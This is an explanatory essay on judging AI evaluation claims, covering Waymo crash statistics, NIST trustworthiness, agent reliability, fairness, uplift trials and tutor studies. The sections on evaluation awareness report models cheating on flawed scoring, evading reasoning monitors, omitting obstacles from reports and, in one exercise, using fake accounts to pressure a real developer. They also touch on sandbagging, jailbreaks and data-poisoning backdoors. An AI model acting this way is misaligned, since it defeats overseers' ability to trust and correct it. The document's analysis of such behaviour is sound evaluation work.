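Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) gives the distance driven as 271 million miles and notes that the difference was larger for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

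If 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction from the human total, that total is about 1,026, and Waymo's cars were in about 185. The human total estimates how many crashes people would have had driving the same miles, so the result depends on how well the estimate matches Waymo's driving.

A human crash rate used to judge Waymo's taxis first has to come from similar roads. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a human rate that included many freeway miles would make a city taxi look worse than it is. Crash rates also vary between neighbourhoods and between day and night, so the fairest human rate would give most weight to the places and times in which Waymo drives most.

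The share of crashes that gets reported has to match too. People don't call the police after every minor injury, while a company can record every collision its cars are in. Suppose the police hear about only two thirds of human injury crashes. Their records would show 684 crashes instead of 1,026, and Waymo's reduction would appear to be 73%. Correcting for unreported crashes is fair, but the size of the correction is another estimate.

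The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own study. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. That works out to about 64 Waymo crashes. Allowing for chance in that count alone, the true reduction could be between about 61% and 76%.

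Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Figures for one city are less certain, because a city with a tenth of the miles would have only about six crashes at the average rate. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical of the whole study, arguing that crash data is much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

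### How to read a claim of "human level" or "superhuman"

The following steps work for any claim of this kind, including the one in the supplier's advertisement. The example here is the claim that Waymo's cars are "superhuman drivers".

1. **Replace the adjective with the measurement.** Waymo's figure is for injury crashes per mile, whoever caused them. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) has a higher figure because it counts only serious crashes. Neither figure covers other parts of driving, such as obeying police directions.
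2. **Find out who the people were.** An average crash rate includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers. Suppose they drive 10% of the miles and have 40% of the crashes. Everyone else would then crash at two thirds of the average rate, and Waymo's reduction compared with them would be 73%.
3. **List what differed between the two sides.** The main differences here are the roads, the times of day and the reporting. Weather could also matter if the company keeps its cars off the road in storms.
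4. **Check who decided the results.** Waymo calculated the 82% itself. The IIHS also found a large reduction, although it used fewer miles and its 68% isn't a direct check on a figure for injury crashes.
5. **Work out the margin on both sides.** With 185 crashes, chance in Waymo's count changes the reduction by only about 3 points either way. The human estimate is probably a much larger source of error.
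6. **Change the most doubtful number and recalculate.** If the human estimate were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would still be 64%. It would have to be about five and a half times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear.
7. **Write down the strongest claim that is left.** On the roads where they have operated, Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver. "Superhuman" would also suggest that they drive better than a careful person on any road, which neither Waymo nor the IIHS has measured.

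## Testing trustworthiness

Even if the product reads chest films about as well as a radiologist, as the supplier claims, the hospital could still have good reasons not to rely on it. The product might change its answer when the archive sends the same film twice, miss pneumonia more often in one group of patients than in another, or fail when somebody tampers with a file.

### NIST's seven characteristics

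NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Tests can measure parts of most of them, but every one also needs judgement or documents.

| Characteristic | What the hospital can measure | What needs judgement or documents |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Accuracy, and how often repeated readings agree | Whether the films represent its patients |
| Safe | How often failures happen and how much harm they do | How much harm is acceptable |
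| Secure and resilient | How long skilled attackers need to break in, and how fast the product recovers | Which attackers to prepare for |
| Accountable and transparent | Whether the logs are complete | Who answers for a mistake, and what data the supplier trained on |
| Explainable and interpretable | Whether an explanation matches what the answer depends on | Whether it makes sense to the doctor who reads it |
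| Privacy-enhanced | Whether an attacker can recover patients' details | Which uses of the data patients have agreed to |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Error rates for each group | Which groups and which error rates matter |

NIST treats being "valid and reliable" as necessary for trustworthiness, and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. For example, a test can show that an AI system misses 4% of pneumonia cases, but people must decide whether that rate is acceptable.

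Accountability is the hardest of the seven to test. If the product misses a pneumonia and the patient dies, contracts and laws determine who is responsible, and testing the product on more films can't settle that. Transparency also depends mostly on documents. NIST notes that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system has these faults.

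NIST uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it did and what the output means to the user. Some of this can be tested. Suppose the product draws a box to show which patch made it flag a film. The hospital can blank out the box and run the film again. If the product's confidence score doesn't change, the box probably didn't show what the answer depended on, unless a second patch on the film was also enough to make the product flag it.

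### Reliability

Suppose the hospital also tests an AI agent that books follow-up scans, and the agent succeeds on 80% of independent tries. Its pass@5, the chance of at least one success in five tries, is 99.97%. Its pass^5, the chance that all five tries succeed, is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To have a 90% chance of succeeding five times in a row, the agent would need to succeed on about 98% of tries.

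The 33% figure is right only if every booking is equally hard. If the agent failed on the same bookings every time, its pass^5 would be 80%, so measuring its reliability requires repeated runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that failures are easier to deal with when they fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks. The hospital could give those bookings to its staff, but not if the agent fails on different ones each time.

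#### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues, who made that comment, tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

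They used twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions:

| Dimension | How they tested it |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the results, the steps taken and the cost |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed data formats |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was, then compared that with the result |
| Safety | Had an AI model search the logs for broken rules and rate the harm |

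An agent's consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, so an agent that never succeeds gets a perfect consistency score. Buyers therefore need to see accuracy next to this score. Using only five runs also slightly overstates the consistency of an erratic agent, since one that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

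Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which the researchers calculate as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Many agents that could solve a task did not solve it on every run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more.

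Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Their stated confidence became better calibrated, but on GAIA they got no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

The slow progress may partly reflect how the overall score is calculated. Two ninths of the score comes from tests with tool failures and changed formats, where most models were already close to the maximum and had little room to improve. The low consistency on repeated runs is stronger evidence, because those scores had plenty of room to rise.

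The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. Its newest models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both have successors, so it can't show how reliable the best agents are now. But it gives buyers a good reason to ask for repeated runs rather than assume that a more accurate model is more reliable.

The reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. The Princeton comment suggests that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable when a person reviews its actions but inadequate when it acts alone.

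### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If the agent completes 1,000 test bookings without a serious failure, the hospital still can't conclude that serious failures never happen. When each trial has a chance p of failure, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

For 1,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the hospital would need about 3 million clean trials. A single failure in 1,000 trials would raise the limit only to about 0.47%.

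Other industries have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Regulators therefore also rely on analysis. The US nuclear regulator, for example, models thousands of ways a reactor could fail. Nobody can yet break a large neural network down into parts with known failure rates, so AI developers have less analysis to supplement their test results.

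The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of ten requests are closer to 10 independent trials than to 1,000. The hospital can learn more by concentrating its trials on situations where it expects trouble. Suppose 2% of bookings involve patients who share a name with someone else. A thousand trials on those bookings without a failure would limit this source of failure to 0.3% of 2%, or 60 in a million bookings, but would set no limit on failures in the other 98%.

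Rare failures also differ in how much harm they do, which an average can hide. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity)

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits minor violations on 20% of tasks scores 0.95, as does one that commits serious violations on 5%. If "minor" means a badly formatted letter and "serious" means a cancelled cancer scan, no hospital would consider the two agents equally safe. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster.

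### When someone is looking for a failure

An average failure rate can understate the risk from attackers, who look for failures rather than coming across them by accident. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 makes the report-writing version of the product reveal another patient's record. Honest staff would seldom come across such a prompt, and the supplier could truthfully advertise that the product resists 99.9% of attacks. But an attacker who tries 5,000 unrelated prompts has a 99% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it or publish it.

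A security result is more useful if it describes the attackers' effort. If four specialists with full access to the software found no way in after 200 hours, the hospital knows roughly what it would take to break in, though a fifth specialist might still succeed. Withstanding a fixed list of known attacks is weaker evidence, because the supplier may have trained the product to resist exactly those attacks.

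The hospital also needs to repeat security tests after updates. Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on OpenAI's latest models, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying it adjusted the models' refusals after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, so these more capable models had become easier to trick in some respects.

Testing won't reveal every weakness. NIST names data poisoning as one threat, in which an attacker tampers with a system's training data. The attacker could, for example, train the product to label a film clear whenever it has a small white square in the corner. If none of the hospital's 1,000 films has such a square, the product could still score 100%. The hospital would have to rely on the supplier's records of where the training films came from and who could change them.

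Resilience, the ability to recover from an unexpected event, is easier to test. The hospital can disconnect the archive during a trial run and time how long the product takes to recover. It should also check that films the product never received appear on the radiologist's list as unread by the product, not as unflagged.

The results of privacy tests, like those of other security tests, are limited by how hard the tester tries. An attacker might be able to find out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data by using the same methods that evaluators use to detect contamination. If the supplier had trained the product on records from a cancer hospital, the presence of a patient's record could be enough to reveal a diagnosis. NIST warns that techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data is scarce, so they could reduce it most for small groups of patients.

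### Fairness between groups

Suppose the hospital runs the product on 1,000 films from each of two groups of patients, A and B. In both groups, the product flags 90% of pneumonias and leaves 90% of clear films unflagged, but pneumonia is three times as common in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Films with pneumonia | 100 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 270 |
| False alarms | 90 | 70 |
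| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 79% |
| Share of unflagged films with pneumonia | 1.2% | 4.5% |

The product is equally good at recognising pneumonia in both groups, yet a flag is much more likely to be right for a patient in group B. The formula for precision, rewritten in terms of odds, shows why:

precision / (1 − precision) = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)]

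If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both groups, the last bracket is the same too, so a difference in prevalence must produce a difference in precision. Therefore, when prevalence differs between two groups, no system that finds some cases and raises some false alarms can have the same sensitivity, specificity and precision in both. More training data or a better algorithm can reduce mistakes, but it can't remove this conflict while false alarms remain.

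The hospital therefore has to choose which measure to equalise. It could raise the cut-off for group A until 79% of that group's flags were right, as in group B. Suppose the product then found 70 of group A's 100 pneumonias and raised 18 false alarms. Flags would be equally reliable in both groups, but the product would be three times as likely to miss a case of pneumonia in group A as in group B.

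Equal sensitivity is probably the better choice for deciding which films can wait until morning, because in that case a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If a flag led straight to a risky treatment, the hospital might give more weight to equal precision. NIST notes that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and applications, so the hospital should record its choice and its reasons.

Even the measurements can mislead. If only 20 of the 100 pneumonia cases in the hospital's test come from a small group of patients, the product could find all 20 and still miss up to 14% of that group's cases in general. The reference answers may also be unfair. If radiologists have tended to overlook pneumonia in one group, a product that overlooks the same cases will appear to treat everyone equally.

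Tests of agents can introduce a further bias when an AI model plays the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real people in four countries. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. Agents also did consistently worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulation was less accurate at predicting results for the first group. A hospital that tested a booking agent only on simulated patients could miss that the agent works less well for some real patients.

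Equal error rates don't guarantee fairness. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced across groups but which people with disabilities can't use.

### Systems that recognise a test

We have assumed so far that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. That is reasonable for a product that only turns images into numbers, but an agent might notice that it is being tested. If the hospital gave its booking agent 1,000 requests in one night, all for patients with invented names, both the volume and the names would be clues that it was a test.

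Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on 10% of ordinary tasks, recognises 90% of tests, and never breaks a rule when it recognises a test. In 1,000 tests, it would break a rule about 10 times, so the measured rate would be 1% instead of 10%. Clean results also become weaker evidence. If the agent recognised 900 of 1,000 clean trials, only the other 100 would be informative, and the 3/n limit would rise from 0.3% to 3%. To correct for this, the evaluator would have to know how many tests the agent recognised, which is difficult to find out.

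OpenAI reported this problem in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), which covers its testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. According to the highlights that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as awareness increases. That is plausible, but recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it.

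In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the situation was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

This is good evidence that what Fable 5.2 is told about a test can change its behaviour, at least in that situation. However, peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, so its near-zero cheating rate in most of the designed situations poorly predicted its behaviour elsewhere.

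Evaluators often estimate a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions the test in its written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, found such remarks in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade news site Forkast. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without writing it down. OpenAI warns that reasoning about graders and oversight may not stay readable in a model's written thoughts as training goes on. OpenAI also writes in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

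When a model is aware of being tested, a real improvement can also have two explanations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving harmful code.

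Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test caused the improvement. An improvement from training should largely carry over to real use, but one from awareness of the test may not.

#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Public benchmarks reveal little about the most serious risks. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on developers' assessments and on the few organisations that can check those assessments.

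One such assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them cause harm unnoticed, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped attention. The report also argues that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some other kinds of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

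Three METR researchers examined the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

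The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models for this review. They could judge whether the evidence Anthropic presented supported its conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

A model may pose a low risk for several reasons, and some will stop applying sooner than others. Limited capability is reassuring only until the next big improvement. Evidence for it also has to come from tests in which the model tried its best, because a model could *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform. Good safeguards could keep working as models improve, but evaluators have to test them against models that may be trying to get around them. Trust in a model's aims could last longest, but evaluation awareness weakens much of the evidence for it.

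METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers a different part of the same report, about AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Low risk in July is therefore weak evidence about models released a year later.

### Should there be a single trust score?

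A hospital manager comparing six products would like a single trustworthiness score for each. Such a score is easy to publish and could put pressure on suppliers to fix weaknesses that buyers would otherwise overlook. Without one, buyers may compare products on accuracy alone, which leaves out most of what makes a system trustworthy. Buyers have to weigh a product's strengths and weaknesses anyway, and a published formula at least makes the weights visible.

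Scores for single properties can be informative. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a tracker from the safety company Gray Swan that covers 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often agents fool the scoring system or cross a boundary to reach a goal. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference that would matter to a buyer.

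But GPT-6.2 Astra's results also show the problem with combining properties into one score. It had the lowest cheating rate in that test, but in OpenAI's own tests it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Its overall ranking would depend on the weight given to each behaviour. A combined score could also count capability twice, because some safety benchmarks largely track general capability.

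The most serious objection to averaging is that it lets strengths make up for a dangerous weakness. Suppose one product scores 95 out of 100 on six of NIST's characteristics and 30 on security, while another scores 85 on all seven. The averages are 85.7 and 85, so the product that an attacker could easily break into ranks higher. NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests using the lowest score instead. That would rank the second product higher, but it assumes that 30 for security is as bad as 30 for transparency, and the two have no common unit.

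A safer approach is to set a minimum for each property that matters. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this for consistency and safety before an agent goes into full use. The hospital could require the product to find at least 95% of pneumonias, give the same answer on nearly every repeated film and withstand an agreed number of hours of attack. A product that missed one of these minimums couldn't make up for it with a better explanation screen.

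Minimums can also rule out good products. A good product with a 95% chance of passing each of seven independent tests has only a 70% chance of passing them all. The hospital should therefore set minimums only for failings it would refuse to accept however good the product was otherwise, and compare the remaining products side by side on everything else.

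## Checking test results against real use

Suppose the product meets every minimum the hospital has set, but has been tested only on the 1,000 stored films. The hospital still doesn't know whether patients with pneumonia will get treated sooner once staff start using it. *External validity* is the degree to which a test result holds in actual use.

### Why a good score may not carry over

Cases on the wards may differ from those in the test. Suppose the product finds 98% of obvious pneumonias and 70% of faint ones. If 7% of the pneumonias in the test are faint, but 30% of those on the wards are, the same product finds 96% of pneumonias in the test and only 90% on the wards.

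Staff also change how they work in response to the product. At its lower cut-off, it flags 96% of pneumonias and 20% of clear films. If the emergency department takes 100 films a day and 2% of them show pneumonia, radiologists will get about 22 flags a day, and only about 2 will be correct. After a few weeks they may stop looking closely. If they dismiss one in ten of the correct flags, the share of pneumonias they catch this way falls from 96% to 86%. Emergency doctors could also become less careful with films the product hasn't flagged.

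Conditions change over time too. The hospital may buy a new X-ray machine, a flu outbreak may bring in younger patients, or the supplier may update the product. A score from March may not reflect how well the product works in October.

### From stored films to daily use

The hospital can approach real use in four steps, and stop if the product fails at any of them.

| Step | What the hospital does | What this can reveal | What it can't show |
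|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the product on every emergency film from a recent month | How it handles an ordinary mix of patients | Faults in the live connection to the archive |
| Silent running | Runs it on new films but hides the flags from staff | Delays, lost films and the number of flags per day | How staff react to flags |
| Randomised trial | Shows staff the flags on days chosen by chance | Whether patients get treated sooner | What happens after later changes |
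| Monitoring | Keeps recording misses and false alarms after the purchase | A decline after an update or a change of equipment | What would have happened without the product |

Silent running takes patience, because at two cases a day the hospital needs 50 days to see 100 pneumonias.

For the trial, the hospital could toss a coin each morning to decide whether staff see the flags that day. The main outcome could be the time from X-ray to first antibiotic for patients whose X-rays show pneumonia, as judged by radiologists who don't know which days had flags. Tossing a coin for each patient could exaggerate the benefit, because the flagged patients could take up the radiologist's time and make the others wait longer than they do now.

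Monitoring is fairly easy here because radiologists read the unflagged films the next morning anyway. Over 50 days, they should find about 4 pneumonias that the product missed. If the product's sensitivity fell to 80%, they should find about 20, and the hospital would notice. But only about one unflagged film in 1,000 shows pneumonia, and readers who expect to find nothing may overlook it, so the hospital could mix some flagged films into the morning pile without saying which they are.

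### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study such as this randomised trial, researchers choose the people, the tasks and the outcome, then randomly assign which people get the AI or which tasks they can use it on. They usually compare the groups as assigned, whether or not everyone given the AI used it, because people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for such studies, based on five principles. The outcome should measure the ability in question, and the design should show that AI caused the difference. Researchers should say which people and settings the result applies to, use strong enough statistics, and publish enough detail for others to check the work. The paper also lists threats that are particularly serious in AI studies, several of which could affect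 the hospital.

| Threat | How it could affect the hospital's trial | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Doctors learn from the flags and read films better on days without them, or consult a chatbot on those days | Assign whole departments instead of days, and record all use of AI |
| Learning | Staff are slow with the product in week 1 and fast by week 8 | Allow a practice period and report results week by week |
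| Choice of tasks | Doctors keep urgent cases out of the trial on days without flags | Include every film automatically |
| Replaced model | The supplier updates the product halfway through | Keep one version throughout, or report each version separately |

These remedies have drawbacks. A trial that assigns whole departments needs many departments, and a trial that keeps the same version for a year may measure a product that is no longer on the market.

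The guidelines also lower the p-value threshold for new claims about cause and effect from the usual 0.05 to 0.005. A study would need about 70% more participants to keep the same 80% chance of detecting an effect. This would slow research, but a false finding could influence decisions long after the models in the study are obsolete.

Official guidance on uplift studies is still in draft. On 24 November 2026, NIST issued *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* as a draft of its Special Publication 2400-801. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI.) NIST is taking comments until 22 February, so anyone planning a trial now should expect the text to change.

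### METR's trials with software developers

An early uplift study showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR ran with 16 software developers. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than today's models, in the code editor Cursor.

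The developers had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Fixing the tasks in advance mattered because earlier studies had counted output such as lines of code, which AI can increase without getting more work done.

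Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest (their estimates for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), but they were wrong about the effect of AI. The hospital therefore shouldn't rely on its radiologists' impression that the product saves them time.

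Becker and colleagues found evidence that the size of the code and the developers' familiarity with their projects contributed to the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers warned against applying the result to small or unfamiliar projects, or to later models. The interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, which would not meet the 0.005 threshold.

#### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

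In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the original developers (95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). But METR considered these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

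Some developers refused to take part in the trial, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and that AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The true saving is 31%, but if the developer holds back those three, the measured saving will be 10%.

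Developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the ones they finished would make working without AI look faster than it was. Some ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

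METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the data was only very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to tasks that the researchers choose. METR's experience suggests that the hospital should run its trial before staff depend on the product, because afterwards they may refuse to work without it.

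Studies without a comparison group tend to err in the opposite direction. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long engineers would have taken to write their code without AI. It treats the estimated time savings as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. Surveys are also easy to run. METR (2026) asked people separately about their speed and the value of their work, but acknowledges that respondents struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately.

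### Two trials of AI tutors

Trials of the same kind of product can also produce different results. Two trials reported in 2026 tested AI mathematics tutors and found gains of quite different sizes.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics at 12 schools in Sierra Leone, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year in Tennessee with Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the learning website Khan Academy.

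| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 students in 48 classes | Students behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools |
| Use of the tutor | Teacher-led lessons, about 15 hours in all | Optional help during daily practice |
| Comparison | Usual lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software |
| Outcome | Test based on the local curriculum | The school district's benchmark test |
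| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |

The amount and kind of use probably explain much of the gap. In Sierra Leone, teachers introduced each topic, had students work with the tutor in pairs, then led a class discussion. In Tennessee, students had to practise but could choose whether to ask for help. The median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without the AI tutor.

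Neither trial isolates the effect of the tutor. The classes in Sierra Leone also got tablets or computers and a new way of organising lessons, and those in Tennessee got practice software. To separate these effects, researchers would need a third group with the same lessons and equipment but no AI.

The students differed too. In Sierra Leone, those who were already good at mathematics gained the most, while the Tennessee trial was for students who had fallen behind.

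The outcome measures may also have contributed, because a test based on the local curriculum may detect a few weeks' progress better than a broad benchmark test.

AI help can also raise practice scores while reducing learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that guided students instead of giving them answers avoided this harm. If the trial had scored only the practice problems, the unrestricted version would have looked like a success.

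Chance could explain part of the difference between the two trials. The 95% interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect there could be as small as the one in Tennessee. The interval is wide because the researchers assigned whole classes, and the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of trials, lists only 24 classes per group. If the 1,637 students who took the final test had counted as independent, the margin of error would have been about 0.10 instead of 0.23.

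Google and Fab AI also report a gain of 0.38 for students who completed the planned 12 hours. This is roughly the overall gain of 0.26 divided by the 69% of students who did so, as if students with fewer hours had gained nothing. Yet their estimate of 0.016 per hour implies a gain of about 0.19 after 12 hours. The overall gain is safer to quote because it compares all students in the groups they were assigned to.

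Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the trial. The result therefore can't show how well each model works separately, although it reflects what schools experience when a product updates automatically.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

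A full trial is expensive, so evaluators also look for cheaper ways to observe how people use a system. For its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, NIST (2025) ran a pilot with chatbots that planned meals, planned trips or discussed television series without giving away the plot. The plot secrets stood in for information that a system should protect, such as private data. The pilot tested the chatbots at three levels.

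| Level | What happens | Gain over a benchmark | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | The evaluator sends a fixed set of prompts | None, since this is in effect a small benchmark | None, but it misses requests that nobody wrote down in advance |
| Red teaming | People try to make the chatbot break its rules | Testers can adapt their attacks to its answers | Results depend on the testers' skill and don't show how often ordinary users would see a failure |
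| Field testing | People use the chatbot for a realistic purpose, then rate it | It covers requests in users' own words, and whether they trust the answers | Every conversation is different, so comparisons are harder |

NIST's example results show that a system's risk score can differ between levels of testing. On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk, one meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing and 2.80 in field testing. A television chatbot scored 2.29 in model testing and 4.29 in field testing. The fixed prompts used in model testing therefore made the meal planner look riskier than it did in field testing and the television chatbot look safer. In all three of NIST's examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels, so a good result at one level doesn't offset a bad one at another.

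Free conversations are also harder to score than fixed questions. In one set of 741 judgements about whether a chatbot had broken its rules, NIST's annotators couldn't decide in 111. Field testers are still taking part in a test, so someone planning an imaginary trip has less reason to check the train times than a real traveller does.

### Open-world evaluations

Benchmarks also leave out tasks that take days and involve outside people or organisations. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues propose testing agents on a few long tasks in real settings. People can step in when an agent gets stuck, and researchers study the logs instead of calculating an average score.

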